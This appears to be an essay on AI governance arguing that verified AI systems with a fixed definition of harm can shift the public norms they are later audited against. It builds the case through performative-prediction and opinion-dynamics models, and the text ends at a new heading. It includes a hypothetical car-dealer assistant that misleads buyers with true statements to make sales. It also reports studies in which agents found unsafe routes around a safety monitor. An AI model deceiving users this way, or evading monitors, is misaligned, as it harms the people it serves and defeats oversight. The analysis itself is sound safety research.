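# How verified AI systems with a fixed definition of harm can change the norms they are judged by

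## Verified systems, fixed definitions of harm and the argument for self-reinforcing lock-in

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system behaves as a written specification requires. Engineers developed it for hardware and conventional software, and some AI researchers want to extend it to AI so that a developer could prove a system safe before anyone uses it. A *verified system* is one that has been proven to satisfy its specification, given a model of its surroundings. If the specification forbids harm, somebody has to define harm in a form that a computer can check. If nobody revises that definition after deployment, it is a *fixed definition*.

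A *public norm* is what people in a population consider harmful or acceptable, as shown by their judgements and expectations. These norms change, partly through everyday interactions. The worry is that if most people rely on systems built around one definition of harm, their own idea of harm may drift towards it, and after some years the definition will look right to them whether or not it was right at the start. *Norm feedback* is the process in which a standard changes the public norms by which people later judge it.

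### What a proof of safety covers

The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) set out the plan for verified AI in its general form. Its seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. The plan has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The certificate can range from an upper bound on the probability of a violation to, in the strongest case, a full proof.

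A proof of safety "relative to the world model" guarantees safety in the real world only if the model is accurate. Suppose the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. If a system is proven safe over n steps, then according to the paper, confidence that it is safe in the real world should be at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand and a thousand steps, that lower bound is about 37%. People can also make the model inaccurate by adapting to the system. A self-driving car may complete a million test miles safely, but if human drivers then get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them, the old assessment may no longer hold.

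Engineers can detect errors in a world model by comparing its predictions with observations, such as traffic data for a model of traffic. They can't check the specification's definition of harm by measurement alone, because someone has to judge an outcome harmful before engineers can tell that the definition is wrong. This check therefore depends on human judgement, which norm feedback affects.

Programming has a milder version of this problem. In *Intent Formalization* (2026), Lahiri calls the difference between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap", and proposes translating informal requirements into formal specifications that a machine can check. A proof can then show that the program meets the specification, but not that the specification captures what the user meant. A user who never inspects the code would have trouble noticing a mismatch.

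Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over them, and write that the risk criteria should ideally come from collective deliberation. They did not ask for a single fixed definition, but using one is a way to carry out their scheme, and probably the easiest one to prove things about.

### How far guarantees reach in 2026

No AI assistant in use today comes with a proof that it never harms anyone. Researchers can prove only much narrower properties of neural networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a typical task, which is to prove that no change below a certain size to a given image of a handwritten digit alters a network's answer. They write that neural network verification "remains an open problem". Even these proofs apply to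 a mathematical model of the network. Many verification tools are built on exact arithmetic, while real networks run on rounded numbers, so the organisers had to write special rules for cases that fall within the rounding error.

The gap is wider for agents built on language models, which plan and carry out chains of actions. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and found no system that gives formally grounded guarantees for whole tasks. The worst bottleneck was specification. When language models translated ordinary language into a formal planning language, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations on one benchmark kept the intended meaning. In another study, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes. These figures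 may well change, since each rests on very few studies in narrow domains.

Guarantees are strongest where safety has a precise technical meaning. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) says formal verification can ensure that an agent operates only within approved systems, that sensitive processes stay isolated and that access controls hold. These properties all concern access and containment, and a programmer can state them without a theory of harm. The British research agency ARIA, where Dalrymple worked when the 2024 paper appeared, has also shifted towards security. Its programme originally aimed to show that frontier AI could work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. In the May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann reports that the programme moved £18 million from machine learning to tools for proof, with cybersecurity as the first application. Her reasons include faster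 AI progress than expected and a lower chance of early international agreement on a "gatekeeper" for AI.

The argument below concerns a kind of system that nobody has built yet. It is still useful now, partly because most of the mechanism it describes requires only a fixed definition and a very large number of users. An unverified assistant that follows a written policy on deception could set off the same feedback. Adding a proof makes the definition harder to change, since a new definition needs a new proof, although ARIA's programme aims to make proofs easier to produce, which would weaken this effect. A proof also removes the embarrassing breaches that normally prompt people to reconsider a rule, so the definition may go unquestioned.

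### Why harm resists a final definition

Philosophers have given two reasons to doubt that the people who define harm can simply get the definition right, at least permanently.

Friedrich Waismann argued that empirical concepts have *open texture*: however carefully people define a term, a case may turn up that the definition does not settle. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law. A rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers cars, but its author may never have thought about roller skates or toy cars, and the word "vehicle" does not settle whether they are banned. In law, judges decide such cases as they arise. A fixed definition of harm also gives an answer in every new case, because a computer must be able to apply it, but nobody has considered whether that answer is a good one.

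Walter Bryce Gallie pointed to a different difficulty in 1956, which is that some concepts are *essentially contested*. People share an abstract idea, such as social justice, but still disagree about its proper use even when they consider all the same cases. Harm looks like a concept of this kind. People can disagree about whether it is a harm to be offended, or to lose a job to a fair competitor. More foresight would not settle such questions, because the dispute is about what matters.

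Dalrymple and colleagues concede much of this. They call harm a vague predicate, since in edge cases it is controversial whether anyone has been harmed, and they see a similar problem with requiring that a system never lie. Developers can instead use a proxy, something easier to define and measure that usually goes along with harm. But a proxy that works well in normal situations can stop tracking harm once a capable system optimises against it.

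### An assistant that never lies

For example, suppose an assistant keeps an internal record that marks each statement as true, false or unknown, and its developers have proved that it never asserts a statement it marks as false. They define deception as asserting what one marks as false, and they advertise the assistant as never deceiving, which is correct by that definition.

The example favors the developers by assuming that the proof is sound and the record of marked statements is honest. Dalrymple and colleagues note that nobody has a reliable way to extract "beliefs" from an opaque model, and the example assumes this problem is solved.

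Now a used-car dealer uses the assistant to answer buyers' questions. A buyer asks whether the gearbox has ever given trouble. It failed in April, but the assistant replies that the car passed its inspection in March. This is true, and the buyer goes home believing that the gearbox is fine. The assistant said nothing false, so by the definition it did not deceive the buyer. Commercial pressure makes such answers likely. If the dealer rewards sales and the proof rules out lies, the assistant can still use misleading truths to sell cars, much as the agents in Dantas and colleagues' review found unsafe routes around a monitor.

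Consider a scale for how wrong it is to mislead someone with true statements, from 0 (not wrong at all) to 1 (entirely wrong). In this invented example, the public's rating before deployment is 0.8, while the definition implies 0 because it leaves the practice out. A user who encounters the practice every day in a system certified as honest has some reason to consider it honest, even if one could object that leaving a practice out of a definition implies no rating at all.

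The *measured disagreement* is the distance between the fixed definition and public judgement that a survey or audit finds at a given time. Here it starts at 0.8. If the public answer has dropped to 0.3 ten years later, measured disagreement is also 0.3, and the developers can report that the gap has more than halved even though they have not changed the definition.

### Degrees of lock-in

*Value lock-in* is a state in which a set of values becomes dominant and very hard to change, whatever its merits. Writers differ over how hard change must be. In *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill compares society to molten glass, which may cool, set and "become much harder to change" (quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, 2022). In this weak sense of lock-in, reversal is difficult but still possible. A stronger definition, one of those collected in *What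 is lock-in?*, requires that a property of the world will very probably hold for a very long time. The strongest of the three, in EA Forum's *Value lock-in*, covers only values that "can no longer be altered" and that determine the long-term future of all life originating on Earth.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman instead define the term through uncertainty. A feature of the world is locked in at some moment if there was notable uncertainty about its long-run outcome before that moment and much less afterwards. For global values, this means that powerful actors might once have adopted many different values, but now all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to leave it. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill considers this the best available definition, but observes that it has no sharp boundary, since nobody has said how much uncertainty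 is "notable".

MacAskill also argues that lock-in does not require change to be impossible. In some of the central cases, people in power could alter the arrangement but never do. A definition of deception would be locked in this way if its developers could easily rewrite it but nobody asked them to. He adds that weak lock-in can grow into strong lock-in. A government that has secured itself for ten years can use the time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty, a process he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Similarly, if a definition survives its first review because public opinion has moved slightly in its favour, opinion may favour it more by the second. The comparison is loose because a definition, unlike MacAskill's rulers, does not act to keep itself in place.

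### The argument in five steps

1. Most people use systems that work under one fixed definition of harm. (Empirical.)
2. Using these systems moves public norms towards the definition, whether or not the definition is right. (Empirical.)
3. Regulators, developers and users assess the definition by those same norms. (Partly empirical, partly conceptual.)
4. So measured disagreement shrinks, whatever the merit of the definition. (Conceptual: it follows from the steps above.)
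5. So pressure to correct the definition fades. (Empirical.)

Step 4 is close to arithmetic, because the distance between two points falls when one stays still and the other moves towards it. This happens whatever the merit of the assistant's definition. A stricter definition might count every misleading truth as a full deception and so imply a value of 1. Measured disagreement would then start at 0.2, exposure would pull the public upwards, and the gap would close again. The two definitions contradict each other, yet the same sort of evidence would appear to support both.

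The argument depends on the clause "whether or not the definition is right" in step 2. If people come to accept misleading truths because they have thought about the matter, encountered the cases and found better reasons than they had before, their agreement is a sign that the definition had merit, and the argument no longer applies. It applies only if people's views would have drifted the same way even if the definition were wrong. Surveys that record only the size of the change can't show whether it came from this kind of drift or from learning.

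There is decent evidence that AI systems can change people's moral judgements. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that people who discussed moral vignettes with a chatbot changed their judgements in the direction the experimenters had chosen, and that the change was still there 14 days later. But that chatbot was trying to persuade them, whereas the car dealer's assistant misleads people without ever arguing that this is fine. The study therefore doesn't show whether mere exposure has the same effect. The direction of the effect is also uncertain. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models a technology that stops its users from acting selfishly. The restriction makes a promise to cooperate credible, which leads conditional cooperators, who cooperate only when others will, to cooperate. But it also gives selfish people a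 material advantage, so the share of conditional cooperators falls over time, and in mixed populations adoption of the technology ends at zero. In this model, using a moral machine makes the population less moral and then eliminates the machine, which would undo both the first and second steps of the argument.

Ammann's programme supports the idea that public norms are the right test of a definition, since it aims for specifications "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". A survey taken after years of exposure measures what the public endorses now, which may differ from what it would endorse on reflection. The third step of the argument holds in practice if reviewers treat the two as the same, but fails if they insist on reflective endorsement or test the definition against opinion from before deployment. Surveys can't settle the philosophical question of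 whether later agreement can justify a definition at all.

The last step is that a slow regulator has less and less reason to act. Suppose it reopens the definition of harm whenever measured disagreement exceeds 0.5. In the example, it would act in the first year, when disagreement is 0.8, but not in the tenth, when it is 0.3. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a related mechanism, the "trust trap", for assistants that stay aligned to what a user wanted in the past. Close alignment builds trust, trust leads to heavy use, and heavy use gives the assistant enough influence to hold the user to those old preferences. On this account, control requires both the power to override a system and the ability to notice when an override is needed, and people can lose that ability while keeping the power. Flattering assistants make this worse by hiding the gap that would have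 prompted a correction.

Pressure can also come from people whose judgement the assistant has not shaped. A buyer stranded by a broken gearbox knows without a survey that something went wrong. Direct experience of injury is an *independent anchor*, a source of moral judgement that the deployed system does not influence. The more of these anchors a society keeps, the weaker the inference from the fourth step to the fifth.

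### Switching costs, manipulation and retraining

In economics, "lock-in" means that people can keep using a standard they think is inferior because switching costs are too high. The stock example is the QWERTY keyboard, which a better layout might fail to displace because typists have learned QWERTY and manufacturers build for it. (Economists dispute whether QWERTY really is worse.) That meaning does not fit here. If switching costs were the only cause in the running example, the public would still say 0.8 ten years later, and an audit would find a large and steady disagreement. Norm feedback lowers the public's number itself. The two can operate together, and an expensive new proof would be an ordinary switching cost.

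Unlike manipulation, norm feedback doesn't require anyone to intend it. A company would be manipulating the public if it designed its assistant to make people more tolerant of true but misleading statements, and the remedy would be to find the company and stop it. With norm feedback, the developers may sincerely believe their definition and might be dismayed to learn that it was changing anyone's mind, so an inquiry into their motives would find no intent to manipulate.

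Norm feedback is most easily confused with the loop in which the system itself keeps learning from its users. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this loop with one AI and N − 1 people, who all estimate the same unknown quantity from their own noisy measurements. The AI gives people's beliefs a weight of λ₁, and people give the AI's belief a weight of λ₂. Nobody accounts for the AI's belief already containing their own, so everyone counts the same evidence repeatedly. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1, the group is certain to miss the truth, however much evidence comes in. With a hundred users, weights just above 0.1 are enough. In real ChatGPT conversations, Qiu and colleagues found sustained drops in the diversity of users' ideas after new versions came out, though in some cases diversity rose.

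A fixed definition does not change in response to its users, so λ₁ and the product are both zero and the condition can never hold. This does not rule out lock-in, because the theorem of Qiu and colleagues does not cover a source that stays fixed while everyone else changes. In their model, an AI that ignores its users still reaches the truth through its own measurements, whereas nothing updates a fixed definition. Such a definition can become what researchers on *performative prediction*, the study of models whose deployment changes the data later used to evaluate them, call *performatively stable*, meaning that it looks optimal on the data its own deployment has produced.

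## When data gathered after deployment cannot refute the definition

A bank estimates how likely each loan applicant is to default and charges more interest to applicants it rates as risky. The higher payments make them more likely to default. When the bank later checks its records, the people it rated as risky have defaulted more often. The records are accurate, but the bank's ratings contributed to the defaults. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) used this example to introduce the field. Auditors of a fixed definition of harm face the same difficulty if the definition has influenced the people whose opinions they collect.

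### Stable models and optimal models

Ordinary machine learning assumes that data come from a fixed source. The developer looks for the model with the lowest average loss, where the loss measures how badly a model does on a single case. Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed source with a *distribution map*, D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that will appear once model θ is in use. The *performative risk* of a model is its average loss on the data it brings about:

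PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z comes from D(θ).

The model appears twice in this formula, in the loss and in the distribution. A developer can therefore lower the risk by fitting existing data better, or by changing the world so that it produces data that are easier to fit. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) calls the first learning and the second steering.

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. Performative stability is easier to satisfy in one respect, because it compares models only on the data produced by the deployed model, not on the data each alternative would produce if it were deployed.

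Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A label X, either +1 or −1, shows which way the coin leans. The forecaster gives the chance of heads as 1/2 + θX, but the true chance is 1/2 + μX + εθX, where μ is the coin's own bias and ε is the strength of the forecast's influence. The stable forecast has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2, θ is 0.25 for the stable forecast and 0.33 for the optimal one. The stable forecast matches the true chance exactly. The optimal forecast overstates the bias, giving an 83% chance of heads when X is +1 and the true chance is 77%. It still has a slightly lower squared loss because it makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict, which means that even optimality, the more demanding standard, can reward influence over accuracy.

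A developer can check stability with current data, by fitting a new model and seeing whether it beats the old one. Checking optimality is much harder because, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, it requires comparing all possible models, each on the data it would bring about. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write that the data at a stable point "do not refute the optimality of the model", and they compare such points to echo chambers. A much better model may exist, but nobody will find it from the data the current one generates.

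In the 1950s, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that a published forecast can come true even though people react to it. If forecast and outcome both lie between 0 and 1, and the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast comes true. So if public opinion responds continuously to a definition of harm, there is always a stable point, a definition that people would confirm after living with it, though the proof doesn't show that it is a good one. If the response jumps, there may be no stable point. Perdomo and colleagues describe an outcome that is 1 whenever the forecast is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise, so a forecaster who keeps retraining on the latest outcome will alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

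Their main theorem says when retraining settles down. It uses three quantities:

- *Sensitivity*, ε: when the model changes by some amount, the distribution of data moves at most ε times as far.
- *Strong convexity*, γ: the loss curves upwards at least this sharply around its minimum, which pins down the best model.
- *Smoothness*, β: a limit on how fast the slope of the loss changes as the model or the data change.

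If ε is less than γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ. Another theorem shows that a stable model is at most 2Lε/γ from an optimal one, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss changes with the data. This limit is small when influence is weak. For squared loss on a scale from 0 to 1, L and γ are both 2, so the limit is 2ε, which covers the whole scale and rules nothing out once ε reaches 1/2.

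### The dealer's assistant as a prediction problem

To apply this to the car dealer's assistant, treat the definition as the model and people's verdicts as the data. As before, the public starts at 0.8 and the definition implies 0. Let *e* be the strength of the assistant's influence, and suppose that opinion responds once, in a straight line:

public mean after deployment = (1 − e) × 0.8 + e × definition.

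With e = 0.7, the mean falls to 0.24. An auditor who tolerates a disagreement of 0.25 will pass the definition, although the disagreement was 0.8 before deployment. With e = 0.65, the disagreement would be 0.28 and the definition would fail. Influence multiplies the original disagreement by 1 − e, so when e = 0.7, a tolerance of 0.25 after deployment allows an original disagreement of up to 0.25/0.3, or about 0.83. Every definition on the scale would pass this audit, including one that rated misleading truths at 1.

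Suppose instead that the developers revise the definition to match the public mean after each survey. With squared loss, this is the retraining that Perdomo and colleagues study, because the mean minimises average squared loss.

| Definition in force | Public mean that follows | Measured disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.08 |

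After n revisions the definition is 0.8 × (1 − 0.7ⁿ), so it climbs back towards 0.8. This agrees with the theorem, because γ and β are both 2 for squared loss, which makes the threshold 1, and the sensitivity here is only 0.7. Every definition is stable only when e = 1, meaning that people adopt whatever the definition implies.

In this model, a definition of 0 stays in place because the developers never revise it and the auditors accept the remaining gap. Influence alone does not entrench it. The definition isn't performatively stable, since 0.24 would fit the new data better. A tolerant audit can also stop a correction before it is complete. With e = 0.6, the first survey finds a mean of 0.32, which is outside the tolerance, so the developers revise the definition to 0.32. Mean opinion then rises to 0.51. The gap is now 0.19, which is within the tolerance, so the definition passes and stays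 at 0.32.

The straight-line assumption matters, though, because uneven influence can entrench a bad definition even when audits are strict. Suppose people follow one of two conventions, depending on which the assistant is closer to. The public mean is 0.1 if the definition is 0.3 or lower, 0.8 if it is 0.6 or higher, and rises in a straight line between those points. A definition of 0.1 then produces a public mean of exactly 0.1. It would pass an audit that allowed no gap between the two, and developers who started from 0 and revised faithfully would stop there. The convergence theorem doesn't cover this case, because between 0.3 and 0.6 opinion moves more than twice as far as the definition.

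### Influence that accumulates

The calculations so far assume that people's response depends only on the current definition, so reversing a change to the definition also reverses its influence. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the response depend on the population's current state as well. In one of their examples, the new distribution is a mixture of the old one, with weight 1 − δ, and the response to the current model, with weight δ.

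In the assistant's case, with the definition frozen at 0, e = 0.7 and δ = 0.2 per year, the public mean falls to 0.69 after one year, 0.42 after five and 0.30 after ten, approaching 0.24. An annual audit with a tolerance of 0.25 would fail the definition for eighteen years and pass it in the nineteenth. Brown and colleagues also analyse developers who wait for the population to settle before each retraining, which can save retraining effort. Auditors of a definition should instead survey people early, because the longer they wait, the less they can learn about what people thought before deployment.

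The public in this calculation keeps some attachment to 0.8, however long the assistant is in use. Now suppose that each year's influence acts on whatever people thought the year before:

new mean = (1 − e) × old mean + e × definition.

Here 0.8 is only the mean's starting point. Even if e is just 0.1 a year, a definition frozen at 0 brings the mean down to 0.28 after ten years and eventually to 0. If the developers revise the definition to 0.28 in the tenth year, it matches opinion exactly and neither moves again, so the revision stops the drift but doesn't reverse it. In this version, every definition is stable once opinion has caught up with it, however weak the influence. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether people keep returning to their original views, which is a question for models of how opinion changes over time.

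Memory also makes retraining less reliable in general. In an example with squared loss, Brown and colleagues show that retraining converges only if sensitivity is below 1/2, compared with 1 without memory. At a sensitivity of 0.6, each revision is 1.2 times as large as the last, so the model never settles. The version of the assistant in which people forget 0.8 falls outside the guarantee because its sensitivity is the larger of e and 1 − e, which is always at least 1/2.

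Two results from 2026 require no restrictions on how predictions influence outcomes. This matters because real influence often changes abruptly. Schools, for example, may give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, and in Wisconsin graduation rates jump at that cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) proves that developers can still reach a form of stability by choosing at random among several models. They need only update their models with a *no-regret* method, one whose average loss comes to match that of the best single model in hindsight. The mixture of all the models the method has produced is then approximately stable, however the population responds, and the result extends to populations with memory. For the outcome that flips at 1/2, a mixture of forecasts just below and just above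 1/2 would be approximately stable.

This method may require a great many deployments. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) reduced the number to roughly d log(1/ε), where d is the number of parameters in the model and ε here is the permitted shortfall in loss. When influence is weak and smooth, as in the 2020 theorem, the developers can average the models in the resulting mixture to get a single stable model.

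This result helps developers who want to stop retraining on data their own model has changed. But it also gives auditors less reason to be reassured by stability, since almost anyone who updates sensibly can achieve it, whatever the model has done to the population. Freezing a definition is not a no-regret method, so the theorems don't predict that a frozen definition will become stable. It still fits the approximate notion of stability well. With e = 0.7 in the one-shot case, replacing a definition of 0 with the best alternative would reduce average squared loss by only 0.24², or about 0.06.

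### Medical predictions that come true by causing harm

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a more concrete version of the audit problem, from medicine. A hypothetical medical centre wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer, because the treatment has side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, and treats only the patients with better prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, but their tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The centre therefore stops treating the people who would benefit, and they die sooner, as the model predicted.

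An invented example with two equally large groups shows what happens to validation. Six-month survival is 70% for patients with slow-growing tumours, with or without radiotherapy. For patients with fast-growing tumours, it is 40% with radiotherapy and 20% without. Researchers often judge such a model by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. The AUC was 0.65 when everyone received radiotherapy. It rises to 0.75 after use of the model has led to radiotherapy being withheld from the patients with fast-growing tumours, who needed it.

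van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that this can happen in a deliberately simple setting, with one yes-or-no feature and an earlier policy of treating either everyone or no one. In their simulations some harmful models raised the AUC by more than 0.1, without extreme treatment effects. The reverse also occurs, when a model improves care and its AUC falls. Anyone who monitors only the AUC might keep the harmful model and withdraw the useful one.

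A different test is *calibration*. A model is calibrated if, for example, 40% of the patients to whom it gives a 40% chance of survival do survive. The radiotherapy model fails this test after deployment, because only 20% of that group survive. van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a model calibrated on historical data stays calibrated after deployment only if its use changed nobody's treatment, or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. Good calibration both before and after deployment therefore suggests that the model was useless for treatment decisions. Poor calibration after deployment can show that something changed, but not whether patients were better or worse off.

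Auditors can likewise compare a definition of harm with average opinion both before and after deployment. If the definition matched the average before and still matches it afterwards, they have no sign that it moved the average. If the gap was 0.8 before and 0.24 afterwards, the assistant or something else moved average opinion toward the definition. An auditor who has only the later figure can't tell whether opinion moved.

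Predictions can block learning even when they don't change the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* calls these "operative" prophecies and distinguishes them from those that transform the outcome. For example, doctors may withdraw treatment because a model predicts that a patient will die, and the patient dies, but would have died even with treatment. The prediction was right, but the death is poor evidence for it. Similarly, people might have come to accept misleading truths for good reasons even without an assistant, but a survey taken after years of exposure to one would give little evidence of that.

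As a remedy, *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and looking for cases where doctors treated patients despite a poor prognosis. Auditors of a definition could similarly give less weight to heavy users of the assistant. This works less well as more people use the assistant, and the argument for lock-in assumes that most people do.

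van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer a trial in which randomly chosen caregivers get access to the model and others do not. That would settle the radiotherapy case, because doctors don't need the model to tell them who has survived. A similar trial of the assistant could show how far it moves opinion. It could not show which group had the better opinion.

### The Black–Scholes formula

In financial markets, a formula for pricing options became more accurate because people used it. An option is a right to buy or sell an asset at a set price by a set date. Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published the formula in 1973, and at first it matched market prices only roughly. *An Equation and its Worlds* (MacKenzie, 2003) reports that Black and Scholes found systematic mispricing in New York, and that prices on the new Chicago options exchange initially differed from the formula even more. By the second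 half of the 1970s, the differences had become economically insignificant.

MacKenzie attributes this partly to traders who used the formula. Black sold them sheets of theoretical prices, and they sold options that looked expensive by comparison and bought ones that looked cheap, which moved market prices towards the formula's. The theory also helped to make one of its own assumptions true, that traders could borrow freely to buy shares. US regulations had prevented this, but regulators later let options dealers buy shares entirely with borrowed money as long as they held roughly the number that the theory gave for offsetting their risk.

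On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% and S&P 500 futures fell 29% (MacKenzie 2006, *An Engine, Not a Camera*). Under the formula's assumption about how prices move, the fall in futures had a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶⁰. After the crash, the formula fit prices less well, and the fit did not recover. Rubinstein wrote in *Implied Binomial Trees* that the formula had become "increasingly unreliable" in the very markets where one would expect it to work best. Its use may have contributed to the crash. MacKenzie and Bamford argue in *Counterperformativity* that traders who hedge with such a model can move the underlying market in ways that violate the model's assumptions, and 1987 is their main example. An auditor in the late 1970s would have found an excellent fit and little warning of the crash or of the formula's later decline.

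The formula's share of the earlier improvement is open to dispute. Mixon (2009), in *Option Markets Implied Volatility*, concludes that the formula refined what option traders were already doing, that not every aspect of pricing changed when trading grew rapidly, and that the new exchanges directly caused that growth. This makes the case a weaker example of theory remaking a market, although Mixon still gives the formula a supporting role.

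MacKenzie doesn't claim that any formula could have made itself true. If an algebra mistake had led Black and Scholes to publish prices twice or half as high, traders who relied on them would have lost money, and others would have exploited the error. Those losses would have provided a check independent of the formula. The dealer's customers have a weaker check, because a buyer with a broken gearbox bears a cost but may blame bad luck or the manufacturer and never connect the breakdown with a true statement about an inspection. A bad norm about misleading truths could therefore last longer than a bad option price.

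### Public verdicts as a target

The comparison with prediction fits the loss function poorly. A bank wants to know who will repay, so it makes sense to score its forecasts against repayments. Squared loss for a definition of harm measures how far the definition is from public opinion, and reducing that distance is worthwhile only if public opinion is the right target.

Suppose that misleading people with true statements deserves a rating of 0.3, and that the public was too strict at 0.8. Developers who start at 0 and revise after every survey, with e = 0.7, move first to 0.24, which is nearly right, then to 0.41, 0.53 and eventually almost 0.8. Measured disagreement falls with every revision, even though the definition gets worse from the second one onwards. Retraining in this example recovers what people thought before deployment, but the developers cannot tell from the survey data whether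 those people were right.

Aiming for performative optimality would not solve this, because it uses the same loss. If one definition leaves people divided and another brings them all to the same mistaken view, the second can have the lower performative risk, since unanimous opinion is easier to match. People who write definitions of harm also don't always want to match opinion. Legislators who ban a common practice may hope that opinion will follow the law, and they would see large initial disagreement as a reason for the ban.

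## How public norms move when one influential source never changes

In the last section's calculations, the assistant drew public opinion down to 0.24 if people kept some attachment to their original view, and to 0 if they did not. Researchers in *opinion dynamics*, the mathematical study of how people influence one another's views, have worked on this difference for decades. Their models show how a single unchanging source affects everyone else and what can stop it.

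### Averaging with and without a memory

The simplest model goes back to the social psychologist John French and the statistician Morris DeGroot, who wanted a procedure by which experts could merge their probability estimates. In *DeGroot averaging*, each person repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions they hear, including their own:

new opinion of person i = Σ wᵢⱼ × (opinion of person j), where i's weights add up to 1.

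In *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017) describe three people in a row. The middle person hears both of the others, who hear only the middle person, and all three give equal weight to every opinion they hear, including their own. They end up agreeing on a weighted average of their first opinions, in which the middle person's counts for 3/7 and the other two count for 2/7 each.

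A *stubborn agent* gives all the weight to its own opinion and so never changes it. If there is exactly one, and it influences everyone directly or through other people, everyone converges to its opinion. *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (Ghaderi and Srikant, 2012) describes final opinions using a random walk. The walk starts at any person and repeatedly moves to a random person whom the current person listens to, until it reaches a stubborn agent. The chance that it ends at a particular stubborn agent is that agent's share in the starting person's final opinion. If there is only one stubborn agent, every walk ends there, so that agent's share is 100% for everyone.

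An assistant with a fixed definition is a stubborn agent in this sense, and it can move public opinion even if most people don't use it. Suppose that one person in ten uses it and gives it a weight of 0.1 each year, and that everyone puts their remaining weight on the public's mean opinion. If the assistant's position is 0, mean opinion then falls by 1% a year. Light use delays capture, since going from 0.8 to 0.4 takes about 69 years, but mean opinion still ends at 0.

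A second stubborn agent changes where opinions settle. In another of Proskurnikov and Tempo's examples, a person gives a third of the weight to her own opinion and a third to each of two stubborn agents, and her opinion ends up halfway between theirs. The second stubborn agent could be a religious text or a rival company's assistant with a different definition of harm.

DeGroot averaging predicts too much agreement, though. The psychologist Robert Abelson found that a very broad class of models ends in universal consensus, and asked "what on earth one must assume" to get the lasting divisions that researchers observe in real communities. Stubborn agents are one answer. Another is the *Friedkin–Johnsen model*, in which people keep returning to their first view:

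new opinion = s × (average of the opinions heard) + (1 − s) × first opinion.

Here s is a person's susceptibility to influence. When s = 1 for everyone, the model reduces to DeGroot averaging. Proskurnikov and Tempo run both versions on the same group of four, whose initial opinions are −1, −0.2, 0.6 and 1. The third member never changes opinion. Under DeGroot averaging, everyone ends at 0.6. When the other three keep some attachment to their initial opinions, they move towards 0.6 but don't reach agreement. Solving the equations gives them final opinions of about 0.17, 0.35 and 0.67.

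Experiments have supported the Friedkin–Johnsen model in small and medium-sized groups, so it is probably the better starting point. It can still include a persistent outside influence. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) use it in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* to study AI that edits what people write to each other. They asked nine language models to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics without changing the meaning. The models nonetheless shifted the posts in consistent directions, such as in favour of gun control and against atheism.

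In their mathematical model, an edit turns an opinion x into m × x + (1 − m) × ν, where ν is the opinion the AI treats as neutral. The AI then acts as an "invisible neighbor" of everyone in the network, with an opinion fixed at ν. Suppose everybody starts at 0.8 and gives their first opinion a weight of 0.2, and the AI has ν = 0 and m = 0.9. One edit lowers the opinion in a message from 0.8 to 0.72. People who read edited messages then express slightly lower opinions in their own, which the AI also edits, and this repeats until opinion settles at 0.57. The total shift of 0.23 is nearly three times the effect of one edit.

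This means the car dealer's assistant can spread its definition of harm by helping people write about their purchases, even if they never ask it about ethics or accept the definition. Tsirtsis and colleagues also studied a feature on the platform X that explains posts about abortion. They traced a bias in the feature to one guideline in the model's instructions, which suggests that a single written rule can set the direction of such influence.

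### An assistant that keeps learning from its user

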